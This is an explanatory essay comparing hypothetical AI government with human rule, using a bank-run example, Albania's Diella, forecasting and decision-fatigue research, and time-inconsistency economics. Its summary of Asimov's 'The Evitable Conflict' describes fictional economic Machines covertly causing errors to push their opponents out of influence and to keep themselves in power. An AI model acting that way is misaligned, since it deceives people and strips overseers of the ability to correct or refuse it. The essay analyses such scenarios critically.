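# Rule by an AI compared with rule by humans: foresight, human weakness and economic crises

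## What it would mean for an AI to rule

Rule by an artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical form of government in which a computer system makes the decisions that elected politicians, appointed officials or monarchs make today. Writers who take the idea seriously start from the weaknesses of human rulers, who tire, take bribes, fear the next election and, in an economic crisis, may put off a painful step until it costs far more. Opponents answer that nobody could hold a machine to account for its errors, that citizens have a right to a say in their own government whatever the results, and that a country that handed over power might never get it back. The philosopher Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician* that 51% of Europeans in a 2021 survey supported replacing at least some politicians with AI.

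To rule is to make binding, enforceable decisions for a population. A decision is binding when people are obliged to obey it whether or not they agree with it. It is enforceable when courts, police, tax offices or payment systems will carry it out against people who refuse. Software has no police of its own, so whether an AI rules depends much more on the institutions around it than on how capable it is. A forecasting model in a finance ministry may use far more information than the minister does and still not rule anyone. But a crude program that stops welfare payments does rule, in a small way, if no official will reverse its decisions.

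### A bank run in a recession

Suppose a country is in recession, and one of its large banks has loans and bonds worth 100 billion on its books. The bank owes its depositors 90 billion, and the other 10 billion belongs to its shareholders. Unemployment is rising, some borrowers have stopped paying, and on a Thursday a rumour leads depositors to start withdrawing their money. The bank can turn its twenty-year mortgages into cash by Friday only by selling them at a heavy discount, so each depositor has a reason to withdraw simply because the others are withdrawing.

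On Thursday, nobody knows whether the bank's loans and bonds are worth 95 billion or 80 billion. If they are worth 95 billion, the bank can eventually pay everyone, and a short loan from the central bank solves the problem at little cost. If they are worth 80 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the bank still owes 10 billion more than it has.

The government has to act before the bank reopens on Monday, and it has to guess whether the bank has a shortfall. If it does, taxpayers, large depositors or other banks, through a levy, must cover it. Better data would show how big the shortfall is, but not who ought to cover it. The government must also weigh short-term effects against long-term ones. Guaranteeing every deposit calms the country at once, but may encourage banks to gamble at public expense. Closing the bank and making large depositors share the loss hurts immediately, while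 the benefit, more careful banking, comes years later, perhaps under a different government.

### Four arrangements

Delegation means handing a decision to another agent. Degrees of delegation differ in what happens if the humans do nothing and in how hard it is for them to undo the machine's decision.

An AI that *advises* might read a bank's accounts on Thursday evening, estimate a 70% chance that the bank is solvent, and recommend a central bank loan. The central bank makes the loan only if the finance minister signs. She may prefer her officials' view, and if she doesn't decide that night, the bank opens on Friday without help.

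An AI that *decides within a mandate, under human override* can act without a signature. Parliament has passed a law that lets the system lend up to 20 billion to a bank in trouble but forbids it to touch taxes or depositors' money. The system makes the loan at nine in the evening. The minister can override it, meaning cancel or replace the decision, with one signature. If the minister does nothing, the decision stands. The override is also less useful than it looks in a fast crisis, because depositors who took their cash out on Friday morning will not bring it back when the minister cancels the loan at noon.

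Suppose instead that the AI *decides unless a hard procedure stops it*. The system closes the bank over the weekend and imposes the 10 billion loss on large depositors. The minister cannot reverse the decision on her own, because that takes a two-thirds vote in parliament or a ruling of the constitutional court. Supporters would say that a week of public anger should not be able to undo a sound decision. The procedure does prevent that, but it also makes a mistaken decision just as hard to reverse.

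An AI that *rules without appeal* closes the bank, shares out the loss and raises a tax to pay for the clean-up, and no minister, parliament or court has the authority or practical means to reverse any of these decisions. Humans may have chosen this system at the start. But if it valued the loans at 80 billion and they were worth 95 billion, only the system can correct the error.

These are legal descriptions, and practice can drift away from them. A minister may receive a recommendation at two in the morning, with a technical annex that nobody in the building has read. She knows she will be blamed if she departs from it and the bank fails, so she may sign every time. The AI is then an adviser in law, but in practice it is much closer to making the decisions. How often officials depart from its advice, and what happens to them when they do, is better evidence of its role than the statute.

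### The vocabulary

*Algocracy* is a system of government in which algorithms make or tightly constrain public decisions. The term covers both an AI with a limited mandate and one whose decisions cannot be appealed, and it can include an AI adviser whose advice officials dare not refuse. Lechterman uses it more narrowly, for an autonomous system that follows its own judgements about justice and the common good and decides when citizens' preferences deserve weight.

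He contrasts this with two milder schemes. In the writer Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", a central system uses citizens' journeys, purchases and searches to work out what they want. The physicist César Hidalgo would give each citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's views, to negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. Such schemes differ in whose wishes the machine serves, which is a separate matter from who can stop it. Susskind imagines the data being used to advise politicians, but a state could let the same system enact its findings with no appeal.

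*Technocracy* is rule by technical experts who were not elected for their policies. An independent central bank is partly technocratic, and the economist Milton Friedman's proposal to replace the central bank with a computer would have made it algocratic. In The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026), the columnist Pallavi Aiyar likens technocracy to algocracy because both would base their claim to rule on results rather than on votes, as an elected government does. *Epistocracy* is rule by those who know most. A state could move towards it without putting experts in office, for instance by giving extra votes to citizens who pass an examination.

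*Legitimacy* is the moral right to make binding decisions for others, which is separate from the factual question of whether people accept a ruler. The large depositors in the example may put up with their loss because protest is tiring, but that doesn't show whether the AI had any right to impose it. *Accountability* is the duty of a decision-maker to explain its decisions to a body that can judge and sanction it. A minister who misjudged the bank can face an inquiry and lose her post. An AI could perhaps explain its decisions, but it is far from clear what would count as sanctioning it, so the duty has to fall on the people who installed it or on nobody.

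### Plato and Asimov

People have long hoped for rulers with more knowledge and less self-interest. In Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates argues that cities' troubles will not end until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy. The future rulers study mathematics and philosophy, spend fifteen years in lesser offices, and reach the highest authority at about fifty. They have no private property or families of their own, so they have nothing to gain from office. Citizens have no procedure for removing them, so this is human rule without appeal. Plato expected the city to decay eventually, because its rulers would miscalculate when to breed their successors and worse rulers would follow.

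In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called Machines run the world economy, one for each region. They calculate what should be produced and where people should work, and war and unemployment have ended. Then small errors appear, such as too much steel in one place and a delayed canal in another. The world's chief executive suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines already allow for disobedience in their calculations and are making the errors deliberately, doing just enough damage to move the movement's members out of positions of influence. The Machines' design forbids them to harm humanity, and they calculate that humanity would suffer if it lost them.

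Formally, Asimov's Machines only give directions that human managers carry out. The managers can refuse, but refusing changes nothing because the Machines factor every departure into their next calculation. This is the most extreme form of the drift from advice to rule, and it happens without anyone amending a law. As fiction, it shows only that the possibility is coherent.

### What has been tried

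Actual attempts are far more modest. A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built another, SAM, with a similar aim. Lechterman describes such candidates as rudimentary programs that let voters question a model about its positions, and none has won an election. Neither Alisa nor SAM fits even the advisory arrangement, since no government had to listen to them. Lechterman also doubts that a chatbot could do the job if it won, because elected officials not only vote and answer questions but also bargain with colleagues, manage staff and sit on committees.

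An artist collective founded Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022. Its chatbot, Leader Lars, drew on the programmes of fringe parties to produce a platform for the fifth of Danes who usually do not vote. According to The Jakarta Post, the party's human members promised to carry out this platform if they won seats, but the party collected too few signatures to reach the ballot. Had they been elected, the platform would legally have been only advice, since the members could have broken their promise.

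Albania has gone furthest, at least in the language it uses. Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his cabinet that would manage and award all public tenders. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quoted the promise that tenders would become "100 percent free from corruption", while Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted the lack of any detail about human oversight. An AI that awarded contracts itself would be deciding within a mandate, but nobody outside the government could tell whether a human would be able to override its decisions.

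The legal texts were much more modest. The presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so Diella's avatar addressed parliament in his speaking time, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* recorded. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha sued the government, saying that officials had used her face and voice for the avatar without her consent.

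A year after the appointment, Diella's part in tenders was still unclear. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE carried in ABC Color, found that the "minister" had no staff or budget, and quoted an expert who thought it little more than government promotion. Investigators were also looking into alleged bid-rigging at the state agency that built Diella. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), which relays the work of a network of investigative journalists, adds that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and that no court had convicted anyone.

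Albania's Constitutional Court gave the clearest account of Diella's status in its decision of 8 October 2026, which dismissed a request by 39 opposition deputies to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. It published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that Diella is a platform for processing procurement data, that it has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. When an authority acts through AI, the official or body to whom the law gives the power to act remains responsible. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) quotes the court as adding that a technological tool cannot "create, extend, transfer or replace" such a power.

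According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional. A third agreed with the dismissal but complained that the majority had addressed questions the deputies never raised.

Rama's own statements have also shifted toward human accountability. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that "a name that can be called to answer" must remain behind every decision of public consequence (Zëri's *Rama*, 2026). He has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him promising that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand.

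So despite its title, Diella is at most an AI that advises, and may be only a tool that officials use to sort data. Gjoni seems similar, though Rama has described it only in outline. Neither is evidence yet of how an AI would govern.

### What to compare with what

Much writing on this subject compares unlike things. The proposal that Aiyar describes would replace "corrupt, self-serving" politicians with AI actors that are "disinterested and incorruptible". Those politicians are the ones in the news, while the machine is one that nobody has built. She goes on to discuss bias and opacity, but the pairing favours the machine from the start. The opposite slip is just as easy. Lechterman objects that elected chatbots would lack the capacities for persuasion and judgment that political leaders require, and plenty of sitting politicians would fail that test too. (He does allow that a more advanced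 AI agent might do the work better than most humans.)

A fair comparison sets an ideal AI against an ideal democracy, or an actual AI against actual parliaments, treasuries and central banks. The ideal AI knows whatever bears on a decision and aims only at the common good, while the ideal democracy has informed citizens who argue in good faith and officials who serve them. Comparing these ideals tests principles, because the question is whether people would still lack something under the AI even if nothing went wrong. A comparison of actual systems must include the AI's training data, its known errors, the company that built it and the officials who hold the passwords. Diella, for example, is a program and cannot take a bribe, but people at the agency that builds and runs it can.

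In the bank run, an ideal minister and an ideal machine would both lend if the loans were worth 95 billion, and both would see at once if they were worth only 80 billion. A real minister or machine would have to rely on accounts drawn up by the bank's own managers, who may have overstated the loans' value. We would want to know which of the two misreads such accounts less often, and whether anyone could catch the mistake before Monday.

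The AI and the human being compared also have to hold similar powers. An AI that people can override should be compared with an official whom others can overrule, such as the head of a bank regulator. An AI whose decisions are final should be compared with a human ruler whose decisions are final, not with a prime minister who can lose a vote next month.

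## The case from human weakness

Set out in full, the argument from human weakness has four premises:

1. Political decisions do grave harm when rulers make them incompetently.
2. Human judgement has systematic faults, and rulers have them like everyone else.
3. A machine could lack those faults and so make better decisions.
4. Where a provably better way of deciding exists, governments must use it.

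If all four are true, a government that could get such a machine would have to use it. Writers disagree about whether "use" means handing over power or only asking for advice.

In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, Bartlett (2016) favours handing power to AI, partly because human intellect is limited. Most people can hold only five to nine unrelated items in mind at once, yet a national leader has to weigh conditions in nearly 200 countries. Each generation must also relearn what the last one knew. Bartlett also cites vested interests, emotions that reason barely controls, and loyalty to groups. People take a sense of identity from their political side, enjoy the contest of an election, and come to feel contempt for the other side. He argues that a machine would have none of these habits and would learn faster. When one driver dies by joining a motorway carelessly, other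 drivers learn nothing, but a network of self-driving cars could pass the lesson to every car.

Bartlett calls the record of human government "dismal" and treats this as obvious rather than arguing for it. In his last paragraph, he concedes that people who faced up to their limits might learn to govern themselves well without machines.

A more cautious version of the argument takes its moral premise from the philosopher Jason Brennan. His competence principle, from *Against Democracy* (2016), holds that it is presumptively unjust to take citizens' lives, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan used the principle to defend epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, but it can also support a duty to consult AI. Ministers would have to ask the system, take its answer seriously and test their own opinions against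 it, but could still reject its advice. The duty would begin only once a system existed that was both accurate and ethical. Until then, governments could experiment with AI advice but would not have to.

A duty to consult an AI is a much weaker conclusion than rule by AI, and it leaves room for the same human faults, because a minister's fear or party loyalty can still distort her decision about whether to follow the advice. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than they did in a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate.

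### Formulas and experts

The best evidence for the argument dates from 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, a trained professional studies the case and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines a few scores. Meehl collected about twenty studies in which both methods had predicted the same outcomes, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professionals. In a typical study, counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes and reading test results and a personal statement. The formula used only school grades and one aptitude test, and it was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

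Later research mostly supported this result. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons and found that the formulas were more accurate in about half. In most of the others the two methods were about equally accurate, and the professionals were more accurate in only a few.

Much of the formula's advantage is consistency. Two pathologists who look at the same slide of lung tissue agree on the type of cancer only about 60% of the time, so at least one of them is often wrong. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the past judgements of each of a group of clinicians, who were diagnosing patients from test scores. For most of them, the formula diagnosed more accurately than the clinician it was based on. It added nothing to the clinician's knowledge, but it applied the same weights every time.

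Political experts did worse than Meehl's counsellors. From the 1980s until 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. The experts typically gave a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock compared their forecasts with a "dart-throwing chimp", which gives each outcome an equal probability, and with simple rules such as assuming that the latest trend will continue. On average the experts did slightly worse than the chimp, and they did not clearly beat the simple rules in any field. Those with more expertise were more confident but no more accurate.

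That reflects badly on the experts, but it doesn't show that a machine would have known the answers. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Formulas tend to predict better than people when the patterns are weak but real, because they detect such patterns and apply them consistently. Nobody predicts well when there are no usable patterns, and Kahneman and Klein gave long-range political forecasts as an example.

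Colleges admit thousands of similar students a year and learn their grades within months, while a government might deal with one banking crisis in a generation. A machine could still help in a crisis, since a rule that falls back on long-run averages would at least avoid the experts' overconfidence, but that advantage is too small to support the argument for rule by AI.

### Tired judges

Supporters of machine judgement often cite Israeli parole boards. A 2011 analysis of 1,112 rulings found that judges ruled in prisoners' favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and that the rate returned to its earlier level after they had eaten. The obvious explanation is that judges reject more requests when they are tired and hungry. If that were right, replacing them with almost any machine would seem humane.

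The evidence is much weaker than its fame suggests. The hunger explanation works only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, officials and a parole judge and learned that the two were related. Boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. In their data, those prisoners won 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they allowed for legal representation, but they did not report how large the remaining decline was.

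Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, offers another explanation, based on scheduling. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. In Glöckner's model, if a judge has five minutes left before lunch, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit into that time, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. If the judge postpones any case that looks too long, the session tends to end with refusals, and the next one opens with the postponed cases, which are more often favourable. When Glöckner simulated a judge who never made an error and never got hungry, the success rate fell in much the same way as in the real data. The simulation shows that the pattern could appear without hunger, but not that Israeli judges actually planned like this.

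There is also direct evidence against the hunger explanation. In *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) studied about half a million cases and 10,000 judges. According to *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), a news report on the research, Muslim judges acquitted around 40% more often during Ramadan, and each extra hour of fasting made an acquittal 10% more likely. Non-Muslim judges showed no such rise. A religious fast involves more than hunger, so the study doesn't isolate hunger's effect, but its results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that hungry judges are harsh.

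The psychological theory behind the parole study has fared no better. *Ego depletion* is the idea that self-control draws on a limited store, which effort uses up. Psychologists usually express such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, with 0.2 counting as small and 0.8 as large. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their own early survey of published experiments put ego depletion at 0.62, while another team that corrected for missing negative results got close to zero. (The parole result, for comparison, is equivalent to 1.96.)

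Laboratories then repeated the experiments together, with plans fixed in advance. Twenty-three of them found an effect of 0.04, though Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that their task left out most of what made the original tiring. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) reports that twelve laboratories using a different task found an effect of 0.10. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-site preregistered paradigmatic test of the ego-depletion effect*, ran the largest test, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. They found an effect of 0.06, which they could not distinguish from zero, although it seemed larger among people who said they felt more tired. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, deny that this test settled anything.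 Together, these experiments suggest that the effect, if it exists, is small.

Laboratory tasks last minutes, so real work may be a better test. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, analysed 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses who had worked for six and a half hours took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just arrived. The tired nurses did not rate callers as more urgent or fall back on their usual answer more often. However, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many forecasts.

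None of these studies tested officials under extreme exhaustion, such as a finance minister on her third night without sleep. Such exhaustion very likely harms judgement, and a machine would have a clear advantage there. But ordinary tiredness is a weaker reason to replace officials than the parole study made it seem.

### The presidents who took no test

Bartlett supports his point about limited intelligence with a table of American presidents' IQs, ranging from 91 for George W. Bush to 182 for Bill Clinton. He credits it to the Lovenstein Institute, a supposed think tank in Scranton, Pennsylvania, but the institute does not exist and the figures come from a hoax that circulated by email in 2001.

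The institute does not exist, and the table comes from an internet hoax that began circulating in the summer of 2001. History News Network's *Do You Know Your President's IQ?* records that the telephone company in Scranton had no listing for the institute and that its two named scholars had published no books. The Guardian printed the figures as fact and later retracted them. The rumour-checking website Snopes notes that Clinton's score is exactly twice Bush's and that pranksters later built a website for the institute to keep the joke going. Bartlett's figures match the copy in the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics' *George W. Bush Low Intelligence Myth Debunked* (2001) except for a one-point difference in the elder Bush's score. The same page says that John F. Kennedy reportedly scored 119 on an actual test and Richard Nixon 143, while the hoax gave them 174 and 155.

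Bartlett published the table fifteen years after these corrections. He called the figures "very approximate", and his case doesn't depend on them, because he thinks even an IQ above 150 is little help with the complexity of governing. His mistake supports his general view of human error better than the table did. An AI that learned about presidents from the internet could make the same mistake, because its training data would include the hoax.

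### Whether machines have the same faults

Meehl's formulas were a few lines of arithmetic. A government today would be more likely to consult a language model. Because language models learn to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing, they could also learn human habits of judgement.

Some of those habits have faded as models improved. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, gave models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Earlier models tended to give the tempting answer, much as people do, while later models mostly avoided it.

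Other faults were worse in machines than in people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. When acting would break a moral rule but do more good overall, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than the people did. In a second experiment, most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded a question without changing the choice. The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a raw model into a helpful chatbot. However, the models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

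If the same leaning carried over to economic policy, a minister who asked "Should we close the bank?" might get different advice from one who asked "Should we keep it open?" Goldberg's formulas could not fail in this way, because they took only numbers as input. Newer models may do better than the ones in these experiments, but someone has to test them for each bias, because a machine that doesn't get hungry or want to be re-elected may still be swayed by the wording of a question.

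### From better predictions to better government

Even if a machine predicted better than any official, a decision would still depend on a view about what matters. In the bank run, no forecast could determine who should cover the shortfall.

Decision-makers also need to know what an action would change. A formula that predicts which students will fail doesn't show whether tutoring would help them pass. The data may not contain the answer either. A parole board learns whether the prisoners it released went on to commit crimes, but not what the prisoners it refused would have done. A machine that learned from the board's records would lack the same information.

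This makes "provably better" a hard condition to meet. Anyone can count how many grades a formula gets right, but a country that either closes a bank or rescues it sees only the outcome of the choice it made. The duty to use the machine was supposed to come from proof that it was superior, so the argument fails without that proof. This holds even if, as a defender might reply, nobody can show that the machine did harm either. Proof is more plausible for narrow, repeated tasks, such as spotting false invoices or estimating how many borrowers will default. Officials doing such work also face information overload, and a machine can help by reading every loan file over a weekend, which no committee could do.

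Nearly all the evidence above concerns individuals judging alone, but governments use committees, second opinions, auditors and courts of appeal because individuals err. These checks may work to some extent. According to *Heat and law enforcement*, judges dismissed almost 5% fewer cases on days when the average temperature passed 90°F (32°C), and gave prison terms about 6.5% longer. Convictions rose by only about 1%, too little to distinguish from chance. A judge usually dismisses a case alone, whereas a conviction also involves prosecutors and a jury, and the researchers took the difference as a sign that working together softens the effect. The evidence is only suggestive, because juries sit for several days, which blurs any link with one day's weather.

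Institutions can also share a mistake. The Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into creating small schools after a study of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania showed that the best ones tended to be small. The worst ones also tended to be small, because a few unusually good or bad pupils shift the average of a small school much more than that of a large one. At least six other organisations and a US government department joined in without noticing the error. A routine statistical check would have caught it, and a machine could run one on every proposal.

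The useful comparison is between a ministry with its usual checks and the same ministry with a machine added or put in charge. An added machine would read without tiring and make different mistakes from the staff, but putting one in charge could remove the differences that expose mistakes. Ten judges with different biases will disagree, so an appeal court can see that something is wrong, but a single system in every courtroom would make the same error each time and look consistent. Bartlett's self-driving cars have this weakness too, because an overnight update can spread a mistake to every car as fast as it spreads a lesson.

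## The case from governments' inability to commit

Ministers could govern badly even if they never tired, never misjudged a probability and wanted exactly what their citizens want. The best plan today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*. Better advice might correct a minister's biases, but it does not remove this problem.

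*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this problem with a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once people have built them, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are costly. If the government announced that it would never build a levee and people believed it, they would stay away. But people can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government makes the right choice each time, but the result is worse than if nobody had built on the flood plain.

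Kydland and Prescott's policymakers face this problem even though they consider the whole future and are not "stupid or evil". They have no way to make their successors take account of how expectations of future policy affect what people do today. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, so it does not require a conflict of interests. Kydland and Prescott also found it in taxation, where a government that recalculates the best taxes a year later, taking past decisions as given, will abandon its original plan even if nothing unexpected has happened. For instance, a promise of low taxes encourages companies to build factories, but once the factories exist, the government can tax them heavily without losing them.

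Bank rescues work in the same way. In good times, a government may say that large depositors will bear a failed bank's losses. But once a run starts and panic spreads to other banks, paying everyone may do less harm. Depositors foresee this and don't check whether their bank is sound, so the bank can take bigger risks. A wiser government would understand this problem better but would still face it.

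In 1977 Kydland and Prescott showed that a government's *discretion*, its freedom to choose policy afresh in each period, itself does damage. The opposite of discretion is *commitment*, which means binding oneself now to a later action that one will then be tempted not to take. Before 1977 the case for binding governments looked weak. As *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains, a government with discretion could always adopt any policy worth adopting, so a rule seemed to add nothing.

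### A model of inflation

Kydland and Prescott applied the idea to inflation, and in 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it into a model that economics students still learn. Workers and firms first agree on wages, based on the inflation they expect. The central bank then chooses the actual inflation rate. If prices rise faster than people expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people and produce more. In the simplest version,

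output = inflation − expected inflation

where output is measured from its normal level, so that zero is normal. The public dislikes inflation but would like output to be above normal, perhaps because taxes keep the normal level too low. The central bank shares these wishes exactly and tries to minimise the public's loss:

loss = inflation² + *a* × (output − *k*)²

Here *k* is the output people want and *a* is how much they care about output compared with inflation. Let *a* be 0.5 and *k* be 2.

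If the bank can bind itself to zero inflation, people expect zero and output stays normal. The loss is 0 + 0.5 × (0 − 2)², which is 2.

Now suppose people have trusted the promise and signed contracts expecting zero inflation, and the bank is free to reconsider. Output then equals inflation, so the bank minimises inflation² + 0.5 × (inflation − 2)². The minimum is at inflation of about 0.67, and the bank is tempted to break its promise because doing so cuts the loss from 2 to 1.33. That loss is the public's own, so the bank isn't being selfish in reducing it.

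But people can do this calculation too, and will expect 0.67. The bank's best choice then rises to 0.89, and if people expect 0.89, it rises to 0.96. The process settles at 1, where the bank does just what people expect. Output is back to normal, so the country has inflation but no extra output, and the loss is 1 + 2, or 3.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
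|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| The bank binds itself to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The bank has discretion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The bank delivers zero inflation but nobody expected it to | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4.5 |

The last row shows why intending to keep inflation low is not enough. If people expect inflation of 1 and the bank delivers zero, wages are too high, firms cut jobs, and the loss is even greater than under discretion.

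Reputation can partly solve this problem. Suppose a bank that breaks its promise loses people's trust for one year. Breaking the promise gains it 0.67 this year but raises its loss next year from 2 to 3. So it will keep its promise if it gives next year at least two-thirds of the weight it gives this year. A patient ruler can therefore do better than an impatient one, even without a law to bind it.

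### A cleverer ruler with the same goals

Suppose an AI that shares the public's goals replaces the bank's committee and is free to choose a new inflation rate every year. It finds the tempting rate of 0.67 at once, but so does everyone else, so inflation is 1 and the loss is 3, as under the committee. Better forecasts would help the AI deal with shocks, but they would not lower this loss. In banking, greater skill could even make things worse. If the AI always chose the best response to the current situation, and bankers could run a copy of it, they could find out exactly how large a failure would bring a rescue.

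Being bound by rules or having different goals can help a government keep its commitments. Patent law is an example of such a rule. Once somebody has invented a drug, the most efficient policy would be to let every factory copy it. But inventors would stop investing if governments reconsidered patents after each invention, so legislators fix the length of a patent in advance.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed the other solution, appointing a "conservative" central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the model, inflation under discretion is *a* times *k*. If the public's *a* is 0.5 but the banker's is 0.1, inflation falls from 1 to 0.2. The public's loss, measured by its own preferences, is then 2.04, almost as low as under a binding promise. But such a banker does too little to help in a recession, so Rogoff recommended someone more conservative than the public but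 not fanatical.

An angry government would soon dismiss such a banker if it could, so she needs independence, as Bordo and Cochrane (2025) note in their summary of a talk by Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. Many countries have made their central banks independent, though economists disagree about how much this has lowered inflation.

Rogoff's argument implies that an AI ruler with discretion over inflation would do worse if it shared the public's preferences exactly, as its designers might intend, than if it cared less about output than the public does. Designers could, at least in principle, set how much the AI cares about output more exactly than a president can judge how much a nominee dislikes inflation.

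Some central bankers have doubted that they face this temptation. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 1998 that he and his colleagues had aimed for normal output. In the model, this means setting *k* to zero, which removes the inflation problem. If Blinder was right, humans can solve this problem by changing their goals, without a machine. Changing goals is much harder in the flood-plain case, because a decent government can't stop caring whether people's homes flood.

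### Elections

Even a ruler who stayed in office forever would face time inconsistency. Elected politicians have the additional problem that they may leave office before a policy produces results. In the reputation example, suppose a minister cares only about results while she is in office and thinks she has an even chance of surviving the next election. She will break the promise, because she gives next year only half the weight of this year, which is less than the two-thirds needed for her to keep it.

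In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus described what he called the political business cycle. If voters judge a government mainly by the last few months, it can raise spending or push down interest rates before the election, have low unemployment on polling day, and deal with the inflation afterwards. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election.

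The broader evidence is mixed. Everyone knows when an election is due, so people who have seen one pre-election boom should expect the next, and the surprise that raises output in the model should disappear. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen compared budgets across many countries in 2005 and found that deficits did tend to rise in election years, but mostly in new democracies, with little sign of it in established ones. Experienced, well-informed voters may punish governments for running these deficits, or at least not reward them.

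Disasters provide clearer evidence. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 US counties. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. It gained no detectable votes where the government had spent money on preparedness, such as flood protection or earthquake planning.

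Preparedness spending was nonetheless a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because the defences keep working for years, Healy and Malhotra put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and wear. These are averages, and the next project might be worth less if the government had already paid for the most urgent ones.

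Federal disaster spending followed electoral incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent five cents, and most of the firefighting grants in that figure were a response to terrorism. Relief money also went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party, with a county receiving about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote the party had won there in the previous election.

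Impatience is only one possible explanation for the voters' behaviour. Relief usually arrives as a cheque, and its recipients know who sent it, but nobody can see the flood that a levee prevented, and a different president may be in office by the time the levee prevents one. Politicians may also have misjudged the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that people care more about help after a disaster, but voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think.

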